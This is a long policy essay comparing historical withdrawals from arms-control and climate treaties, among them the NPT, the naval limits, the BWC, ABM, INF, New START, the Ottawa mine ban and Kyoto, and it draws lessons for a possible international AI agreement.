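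North Korea's exit went very differently. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls North Korea's withdrawal illegal because it did not give proper notice. Article X supports that reading, since it does not provide for pausing a notice and restarting it a decade later. But if the 2003 announcement counts as a fresh notice, the three-month notice period ended on 10 April 2003, and North Korea has been out since. A more serious objection is that North Korea was already violating its safeguards agreement and should not have been able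 to escape the consequences by leaving. The treaty's parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. According to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), most governments treat North Korea as a non-party, while some UN documents describe its status as uncertain.

North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea went on to carry out five more tests and several long-range missile launches, and Council resolutions in 2016 and 2017 banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, which had earned most of the country's foreign income. China and Russia have since enforced the sanctions less strictly, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Outside analysts estimate that North Korea has around 50 warheads.

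Leaving the treaty did not itself bring North Korea aid or reactors. It won some concessions afterwards, including more fuel oil in 2007 and three meetings with President Trump in 2018 and 2019, but by then it had nuclear weapons to bargain with. It did not need to leave the treaty to start building them. American intelligence thought it might already have had enough plutonium for one or two weapons in the early 1990s, when it was still a party. Leaving mainly freed it from inspections and from its promise not to build nuclear weapons, which it was already breaking.

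North Korea's rulers may well think the bomb was worth the hardship it brought, which has fallen mostly on ordinary North Koreans. Few other governments could get the bomb the same way. Perkovich points out that North Korea got its plutonium before anyone detected it, and that attacking it would have exposed most of South Korea's population to retaliation. A state that couldn't threaten retaliation on that scale would have been much more vulnerable during the three years between North Korea's exit from the treaty and its first test.

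### Iran, which has threatened but stayed

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has never left. According to Perkovich, its leaders secretly began work on enrichment during the 1980–88 war with Iraq, to have the option of a weapon if they again faced aggression on that scale. Iran broke its safeguards agreement by hiding the later work. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching.

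Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended most nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

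In 2018 Trump took the United States out of the deal even though Iran was complying with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Trump objected that important limits would expire after ten to fifteen years and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Restored American sanctions badly hurt the Iranian economy but did not produce a stricter agreement. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one by one, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

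By leaving the deal, the United States therefore regained the power to punish Iran but gave up most of the warning time. The tightest limits on enrichment were to last until about 2030, though critics of the deal can fairly say that some of the warning time would have disappeared anyway as the limits expired.

Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, as roughly enough for one weapon. About 42 kilograms of 60% uranium contains that much, so Iran's stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In April 2026, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, wrote that the location and condition of more than 400 kilograms remained unknown.

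The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the Israeli attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran's parliament responded to the bombing with a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The government has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. Iran says the attacks are the reason, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

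Iran has threatened to leave the treaty at each stage of this dispute. In July 2025, Iranian lawmakers said a withdrawal bill was ready and could pass within a day, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London. European governments were then considering whether to restore the UN sanctions suspended in 2015. They went ahead despite the threat, and the sanctions returned that September.

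The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later, an Iranian lawmaker introduced a bill to leave the NPT and repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal. According to Flatoff, the bill faced obstacles because parliament had not met in person since the strikes began and the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, could veto anything parliament passed. Iran meanwhile submitted five working papers to that spring's NPT review conference, which it would have had little reason to do if it were about to leave.

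The threats continued through the autumn. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reported on 1 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said Iran could leave the treaty if fighting resumed. NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026) reported that on 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament had exit bills ready and the votes to pass them, but the country's top leadership would have to decide. It also reported that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman said Iran was honouring its obligations and that the treaty applied for as long as Iran belonged to it. As of early December, Iran has not given notice of withdrawal.

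Iran has good reasons to threaten to leave the treaty without doing so. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst quoted by DW, argues that Iran can already limit inspections and keep others guessing about its capabilities while remaining in the treaty. Leaving would end that ambiguity without a clear gain. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly see withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. The three-month notice period would give Israel and the United States time to consider another attack. Bayat also thought withdrawal could complicate Iran's civilian nuclear work with Russia, which is involved in the Bushehr power station.

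Iranian lawmaker Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, quoted in Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawing from the NPT. He said Iran should leave only if it already has a nuclear weapon, and that even a parliamentary debate about leaving could harm the country. If other governments reason the same way, a state's formal notice of withdrawal may come too late to warn others that it is building a weapon.

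Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether other governments would accept a withdrawal. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Iran had a fairly straightforward case, because attacks on its nuclear sites are easy to present as extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. David Albright, who heads a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes, told Iran International that nobody would recognise such a withdrawal and that the ban on weapons would still apply. The treaty's text supports Carnegie's view, since it lets the departing state judge whether its reasons suffice. Governments could still refuse to recognise the withdrawal, as many did with North Korea.

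Iran's threats to leave the treaty have so far won it little that anyone can identify. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council again, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia opposed the resolution, and their vetoes make new Council action unlikely, which protects Iran better than its threats do. The US vice president, JD Vance, wrote to Rezaei this autumn to propose direct talks, but the war's unpopularity among American voters explains the offer at least as well as any fear that Iran would leave. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic issues.

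The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to store its enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the material has moved, and the agency asked for access as soon as possible.

Iran's experience weakens the case for staying in the treaty, at least for a state in its position. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is not a party to the treaty, and the United States, one of the treaty's original sponsors, bombed the facilities of Iran, a party that had no nuclear weapons. But Iran had also hidden nuclear work and enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs. Perkovich concludes that an adversary of the United States or Israel that seeks nuclear weapons can expect sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. On this reading, Iran suffered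 from getting close to a weapon without having one, and leaving the treaty would not have helped.

### Five states then, nine now

Critics of the NPT often point out that the number of nuclear-armed states has nearly doubled since the treaty began, from five to nine. The Free Beacon essay on pausing AI uses this increase as its main argument against a similar treaty for AI.

The count of four additional nuclear-armed states includes three that never accepted the treaty's limits, and one of those, Israel, probably had the bomb before the treaty existed. About 185 states have joined as non-nuclear parties, and North Korea is the only one that went on to build a bomb. That is a very good result if the treaty is judged by whether it restrained the states that joined it. The result for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons overall is worse, but still much better than many people expected. In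 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

Neither number measures how much the treaty itself achieved. Most of the 185 had no interest in a bomb or no means of making one, and Kennedy's fear may have been exaggerated. Better evidence comes from states that gave up nuclear weapons or programs that could have produced them. South Africa gave up a finished arsenal. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina ended work that could have led to weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia, and Libya handed over its nuclear equipment in 2003.

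Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they look. Perkovich argues that Libya had no ability to make a weapon and that Ukraine had no choice, because Russia could plausibly have attacked and taken the warheads. Force was also sometimes needed to stop a treaty member from pursuing weapons. Iraq was a party throughout its secret programme in the 1980s, which ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

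### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

South Korea and Taiwan are good tests of the Free Beacon essay's claim that American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Both wanted nuclear weapons, depended on the United States, and joined the NPT.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops in 1971. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, when the United States and Canada made clear that South Korea's purchases of power reactors depended on ratification. Even after ratifying, it continued to seek a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. It cancelled the purchase in early 1976, after the United States had threatened to withhold support for its civilian nuclear industry and hinted that the alliance was at risk. Interest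 in a bomb revived when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he later suspended.

Taiwan started its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It ratified the NPT in 1970 but kept working towards a bomb. IAEA inspections raised suspicions in 1976, and under American pressure Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium. It resumed secret work in the 1980s. In 1988 a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor best suited to producing plutonium.

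In both cases, American pressure stopped the work, which treaty membership alone had not done. A weakening American guarantee had also helped start the South Korean programme. Both points largely support the Free Beacon's argument, but the pressure worked partly through the treaty. Inspectors helped reveal what Taiwan was doing, and Washington could ask both governments to keep a promise they had already made. The threat to cut off nuclear fuel was also more serious because other suppliers had begun to follow similar rules.

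Studies of more countries point to both causes. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for states with little interest in them being more likely to join. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has worked mainly on states that depend on the United States, and that these states usually give up their nuclear weapons programs or never start one. The states that go ahead and are sanctioned tend to be those that can withstand sanctions, such as North Korea, so looking only at sanctioned countries understates how effective sanctions are.

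American guarantees are now under more strain. An overwhelming majority of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, as the Free Beacon essay notes, and Japanese leaders openly discuss their role in Japan's defence. Perkovich thinks allies such as South Korea, Japan and Poland worry less about an American attack than about whether America would fight for them. He thinks they must also wonder whether Washington would lead sanctions against them if they left the treaty. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and imports its uranium, so leaving would put that supply at risk even under a forgiving American president.

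## What happened when states left arms treaties that bound them but not a rival?

The NPT restrained most of the states that joined it, but few of them were racing a rival that the treaty did not bind. Arms treaties between great powers are better evidence on that situation. In May 2026, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its paper, *AI Dialogue with China*, bases this advice on two historical cases. Japan left the naval limits of the 1920s and built freely while its former partners were still constrained. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that in both cases the states that kept their word lost ground to one that did not.

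### Japan and the naval limits

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five countries agreed not to start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936 and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies.

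The United States scrapped eleven unfinished battleships and battlecruisers and completed two others as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan gave up a building plan it could hardly afford, since the navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% of American strength because he expected Japan to do worse in an unrestricted race. The Fleet Faction, a group of officers around Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted at least 70% and never accepted the treaty.

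R Street is right that the limits redirected the competition. All five navies built cruisers of about 10,000 tons, the largest the treaty allowed, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded that limit. The treaty also forbade new American fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, which helped Japan in 1941. But Congress's failure to pay for more ships, more than the limits, explains why the American fleet was weak when Japan left. By 1933 the navy had about two-thirds of the strength the treaties allowed, while Japan had nearly all of its allowance.

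In 1934 Japan asked for the same upper limit for every navy, and the other powers refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In a statement that the U.S. State Department later published, it denied any intention "to proceed to naval aggrandisement". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty but expressed "genuine regret".

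The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits applied to Japan until 31 December 1936, although R Street dates Japan's unrestricted building from 1934. Japan's notice ended the treaty for all five parties, so none of the others remained bound by it after Japan was free. The United States, Britain and France agreed on new limits in 1936, with an escalator clause that let them exceed those limits if a country outside the agreement did. They used the clause to return to 16-inch guns in 1937 and to allow 45,000-ton battleships in 1938.

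In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, Congress voted to build the US fleet up to the treaty limits. Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937, eight days after the United States started the *North Carolina*, its first new battleship since the treaty. Congress authorised expanding the fleet by another 20% in 1938 and by about 70% more in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France. Japanese naval planners calculated that their fleet would shrink from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. By the end of 1944 the United States had completed ten new battleships and Japan two.

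The Fleet Faction had resented a ratio of 60%, so by that faction's own measure Japan ended up worse off outside the treaty. The expected decline was also one reason Japan attacked in 1941 instead of waiting. R Street's account fits the first six months of the Pacific war, when Japan had more aircraft carriers in that ocean and won most of the battles. Over a longer period, leaving freed a competitor with far more shipyards and steel to build without the treaty's limits. The result might be different for a state that could build faster than the other parties to the treaty it left.

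Finke calls the Washington treaty a "relative success". The evidence supports that judgement more than R Street's, at least for the fourteen years in which the powers held back from a battleship race. But Finke also cites the treaty's record as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider could build frontier AI. This is odd, because any party could end the treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason. The treaty is better evidence for requiring long notice, since the two years gave the other navies time to design and order ships.

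### Germ weapons under a treaty without inspections

R Street blames both of the treaty failures it cites partly on the difficulty of verification. That difficulty explains much of what happened under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it cannot explain Japan's departure, which Japan announced in writing.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union already had a germ weapons programme when it signed, and it greatly expanded the programme afterwards. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of it behind research on vaccines and drugs. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, prepared to make smallpox,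 plague and anthrax weapons in large quantities, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year but had no right to inspect the site. R Street therefore exaggerates a little when it writes that the compliant states never saw the Soviet violation coming, although they did miss its scale. That became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin's admission followed in 1992.

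R Street says South Africa and Iraq also built germ weapons after the convention. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so Iraq was not yet a party during its 1980s programme.

It is much harder to find anything the Soviet Union gained by cheating. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and using germs against NATO would have risked nuclear retaliation. The United States also gave up less than R Street implies. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States would probably have had no germ weapons even without a treaty.

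The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence that cheating benefits a state. Cheating on an AI agreement might bring greater benefits. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons in storage for a war that never came, but a state could use a secretly trained model every day, for research or hacking, without revealing where the model came from.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, its old rival, Russia, was still bound by it and complying. The United States was worried instead about newer missile powers, which the treaty had never covered.

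The treaty rested on the idea that if neither side could protect itself, neither would dare to strike first or need more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. It allowed each country two interceptor sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. On 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw. In a statement that Finke quotes, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. He also noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

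Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In June 2002, the day after the United States left, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. START II had never entered into force, so the announcement did not end any working limit. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty that would cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 2012. New START reduced the number again. The arms race that critics of the withdrawal had predicted did not happen for more than a decade.

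In March 2018, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons that would be hard for missile defences to stop, and described them as Russia's answer to the American exit. They included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at very high speed and that can manoeuvre on the way to its target. Russia put the first Avangards into service in December 2019. But Putin had reasons to blame Washington, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s, long before Bush withdrew, so Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway.

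The United States has deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed. But the treaty forbade a defence of the whole country and would not have allowed these sites. President Clinton had tried to negotiate an amendment to permit a small defence, and Russia refused. The interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests up to the end of 2023.

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the American mainland, so the danger Bush cited was real. The interceptors offer some protection against a few such missiles and almost none against a full Russian attack. In 2025 Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would also have banned. China says American missile defences threaten its ability to retaliate, and many analysts think they are one reason it is building more nuclear weapons.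 China was never a party to the treaty but had benefited from its limit on American defences.

### The missile ban that did not cover China

China gained more than any other country outside the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

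Each side could inspect the other's sites for thirteen years, until May 2001. American officials later said that Russia began flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The timing fits the view that inspections deter cheating, although by then Russia also had more to fear from its neighbours' missiles, including China's. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and accused the Americans of placing launchers in Romania that could fire forbidden missiles.

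For the next five years, Washington knew about the violation but could not make Russia stop. Dodge and Hochberg describe a similar failure under the Treaty of Versailles, when other governments knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to act. Detecting a violation achieves little unless the other parties have a response that hurts the violator more than the violation helps it. Leaving the INF Treaty was not such a response, because it let Russia openly deploy the missiles it had been hiding.

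The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left on 2 August. Its formal reason was Russia's 9M729 missile, but Trump had also complained that China was building intermediate-range missiles while the United States could not. In 2017, Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

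The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military give estimates of the missiles in each class.

| Chinese ground-launched missiles | Range in kilometres | 2020 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 300–1,000 | more than 600 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000–3,000 | more than 150 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000–5,500 | more than 200 | 500 |
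| Cruise | more than 1,500 | more than 300 | 400 |

The later figures add up to 3,100 missiles. A few of the short-range ones may have ranges below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and part of the increase since 2020 may reflect better intelligence. Even so, China had at least several hundred missiles of a kind the treaty banned the United States from having.

China gained a clear advantage by staying outside the INF Treaty. The treaty removed Soviet missiles that could have reached China and kept the United States from stationing its own in Asia. Meanwhile, China built missiles that can hit American air bases in Japan and Guam and, in some versions, ships at sea. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to accept the same ban, but China did not. Joining would have meant destroying most of its missile force in exchange for limits that the other two already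 observed.

But the missile count overstates China's advantage. The treaty covered only ground-launched weapons, so the United States kept thousands of cruise missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. Ground-launched missiles are cheaper to base and harder to find, but the United States needs allies to host them, and most Asian governments were reluctant. China can put its launchers on its own territory, so it would have had an advantage in this class of weapon even without the treaty.

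Leaving the treaty did not close the gap quickly. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, but did not send a launcher of the new type abroad until April 2024, when the Army brought its Typhon system to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. A Typhon battery holds sixteen missiles ready to fire. Withdrawal legally allowed the Army to build these weapons, but it still had to develop them, pay for them and find somewhere to put them.

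Russia suspended its participation as soon as the Americans did. Putin then offered not to station such missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, it declared its offer void, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had also begun firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Russia gained more from the 9M729 than the Soviet Union did from its biological weapons, because Russia was fighting a war in which it could use the missile.

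Supporters of the American exit can fairly reply that by 2019 the treaty was restraining the United States but not Russia or China. The case against leaving is mostly about timing. If the Army had developed its missiles as far as the treaty allowed before Washington gave notice of withdrawal, the United States would have spent less time with neither a limit on Russia's missiles nor comparable missiles of its own.

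### New START and the missing third party

The same dispute over China helped end the last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, it promised to stay within these numbers but stopped sharing data about its forces. The United States then withheld its own data. American officials later judged that Russia had probably stayed at or near the warhead limit. For three years the two sides kept to limits they could check only with satellites and other intelligence.

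In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic during six months of talks. The six months passed without negotiations. In late September 2026 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called talks "long overdue", as reported in The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

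A serious argument for Rubio's demand is that a treaty with Russia alone would limit how the United States could respond to both Russia and China. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads and is quickly building more. In 2023 a bipartisan commission told Congress that the United States should prepare to deter both countries at the same time. Forces planned mainly around Russia might not be able to do that.

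China answers that its arsenal is much smaller. The American and Russian military stockpiles each contain roughly 4,000 warheads, so equal limits would either let China build far more or require the other two to cut very deeply. Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials respond to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He called this "a hard thing" for him to do, but also said that a country needs only about ten. Giving up 2,000 would leave about 1,700 warheads in the U.S. stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has.

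On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and mentioned no negotiations on cuts. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. One small sign of movement was that Xi's published remarks, as the Arms Control Association noticed, left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts of their own. This was not an offer to negotiate, however, and the three countries already take part in a similar dialogue with Britain and France that has produced no limits since it began in 2010.

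So far the United States has lost a limit on Russia without gaining one on China. Russia and the United States could both exceed the old ceiling without building anything, because they removed warheads from their missiles to comply and kept many of them in storage. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that each could roughly double its deployed force by putting them back. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wants all five of the original nuclear powers to promise not to do this while they negotiate. Without data exchanges or inspections, each country would have to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the others kept that promise.

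If the United States will accept only a three-way deal, China can block limits on Russia by refusing to join. China loses little by refusing as long as the American and Russian arsenals do not grow. If they do grow, China will face more weapons than it would have under the old limits, which might eventually persuade it to negotiate or might only lead it to build faster.

### Why five countries gave up the landmine ban

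The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did, knowing that Russia was outside. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. For years, Russia's absence did not lead any of the five to leave.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their assessment. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal. They wrote in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian Latvian Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border. The three Baltic states gave the required six months' notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights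 Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026.

The Mine Ban Treaty's rules on war may have hurried the states that left it. A party that is fighting when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine could not leave under this rule, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties answered that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The withdrawal rule is meant to keep the ban in force when armies are most tempted to break it. But a government that expects an invasion can see from Ukraine's experience that it has to leave while it is still at peace.

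The five states have faced few diplomatic consequences for leaving. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Nobody imposed a penalty, and the treaty does not provide for one.

So far, the five countries' gains from leaving are mostly plans. Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to produce mines again, and the Finnish army is starting to train conscripts to use them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. Military planners expect minefields to slow an attack long enough for allied troops to arrive. None of the five countries has had to fight, so nobody can say whether minefields would slow an attack that long or whether leaving has made Russia more cautious.

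The five withdrawals could harm civilians for decades, because mines remain dangerous after a war ends. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. The withdrawals did not cause these casualties, half of which occurred in Myanmar and Syria.

No other country has followed the five out of the treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and it still binds 162 states. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the campaigners' annual survey, reports that its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But there are other signs of damage. Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. In December 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, cancelled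 a policy that had kept American practice close to the Ottawa rules almost everywhere outside Korea. The same survey found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines while still legally bound not to.

Norway also borders Russia, and its government considered the same threat but decided to stay in the treaty. It argued that if countries like Norway weakened the ban, armies elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again.

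## What happened when states left climate accords, and why did the ozone treaty hold?

Diplomats have long feared that each departure from a climate agreement would make the next one easier, as Norway feared with the landmine ban. The United States has refused one climate treaty and left another twice, and Canada has left one. No state has left the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. States are tempted to free-ride on both climate and ozone protection, because the gases spread through the whole atmosphere and every country benefits from another's cuts.

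### Kyoto and the states that could block it

In 1992 governments agreed a UN convention on climate change that set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, added in December 1997, set limits only for industrialised countries, which together were to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7% and Canada and Japan by 6% each, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level.

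In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It did not bind the president, but it showed that a treaty like Kyoto had no chance of getting the 67 votes needed for approval. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* traces the domestic opposition mainly to the exemption for large developing countries such as China and India.

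The senators had a point about where emissions would grow. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before Kyoto's limits applied to any country. But the average person in China still emitted about a quarter as much as the average American, so the Chinese government considered the exemption fair.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36.1%, refused to ratify. That left countries with 63.9%, so the treaty could not have taken effect if countries with more than 8.9% had also refused.

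| | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Share left if it stayed out along with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | 39.7% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.4% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 60.6% |
| Australia | 2.1% | 61.8% |

Russia could therefore block the treaty alone. Japan could not quite do so, but it could with either Canada or Australia.

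These countries held out for forest credits, which let a country emit more than its target because its managed forests were absorbing carbon. In Bonn in July 2001, Japan won credits for up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, more than half the cut it had promised from its 1990 level. Russia's limit was 17.6 million tonnes, but it asked for more, and in Marrakesh that November the other governments raised its limit to 33 million.

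The Marrakesh concession was worth less to Russia than it looks. Russian emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia already had more emission rights than it could use. It could only sell any extra rights, and the largest likely buyer, the United States, had just left. Russia waited three more years to ratify. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help Kyoto's chances in Russia. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

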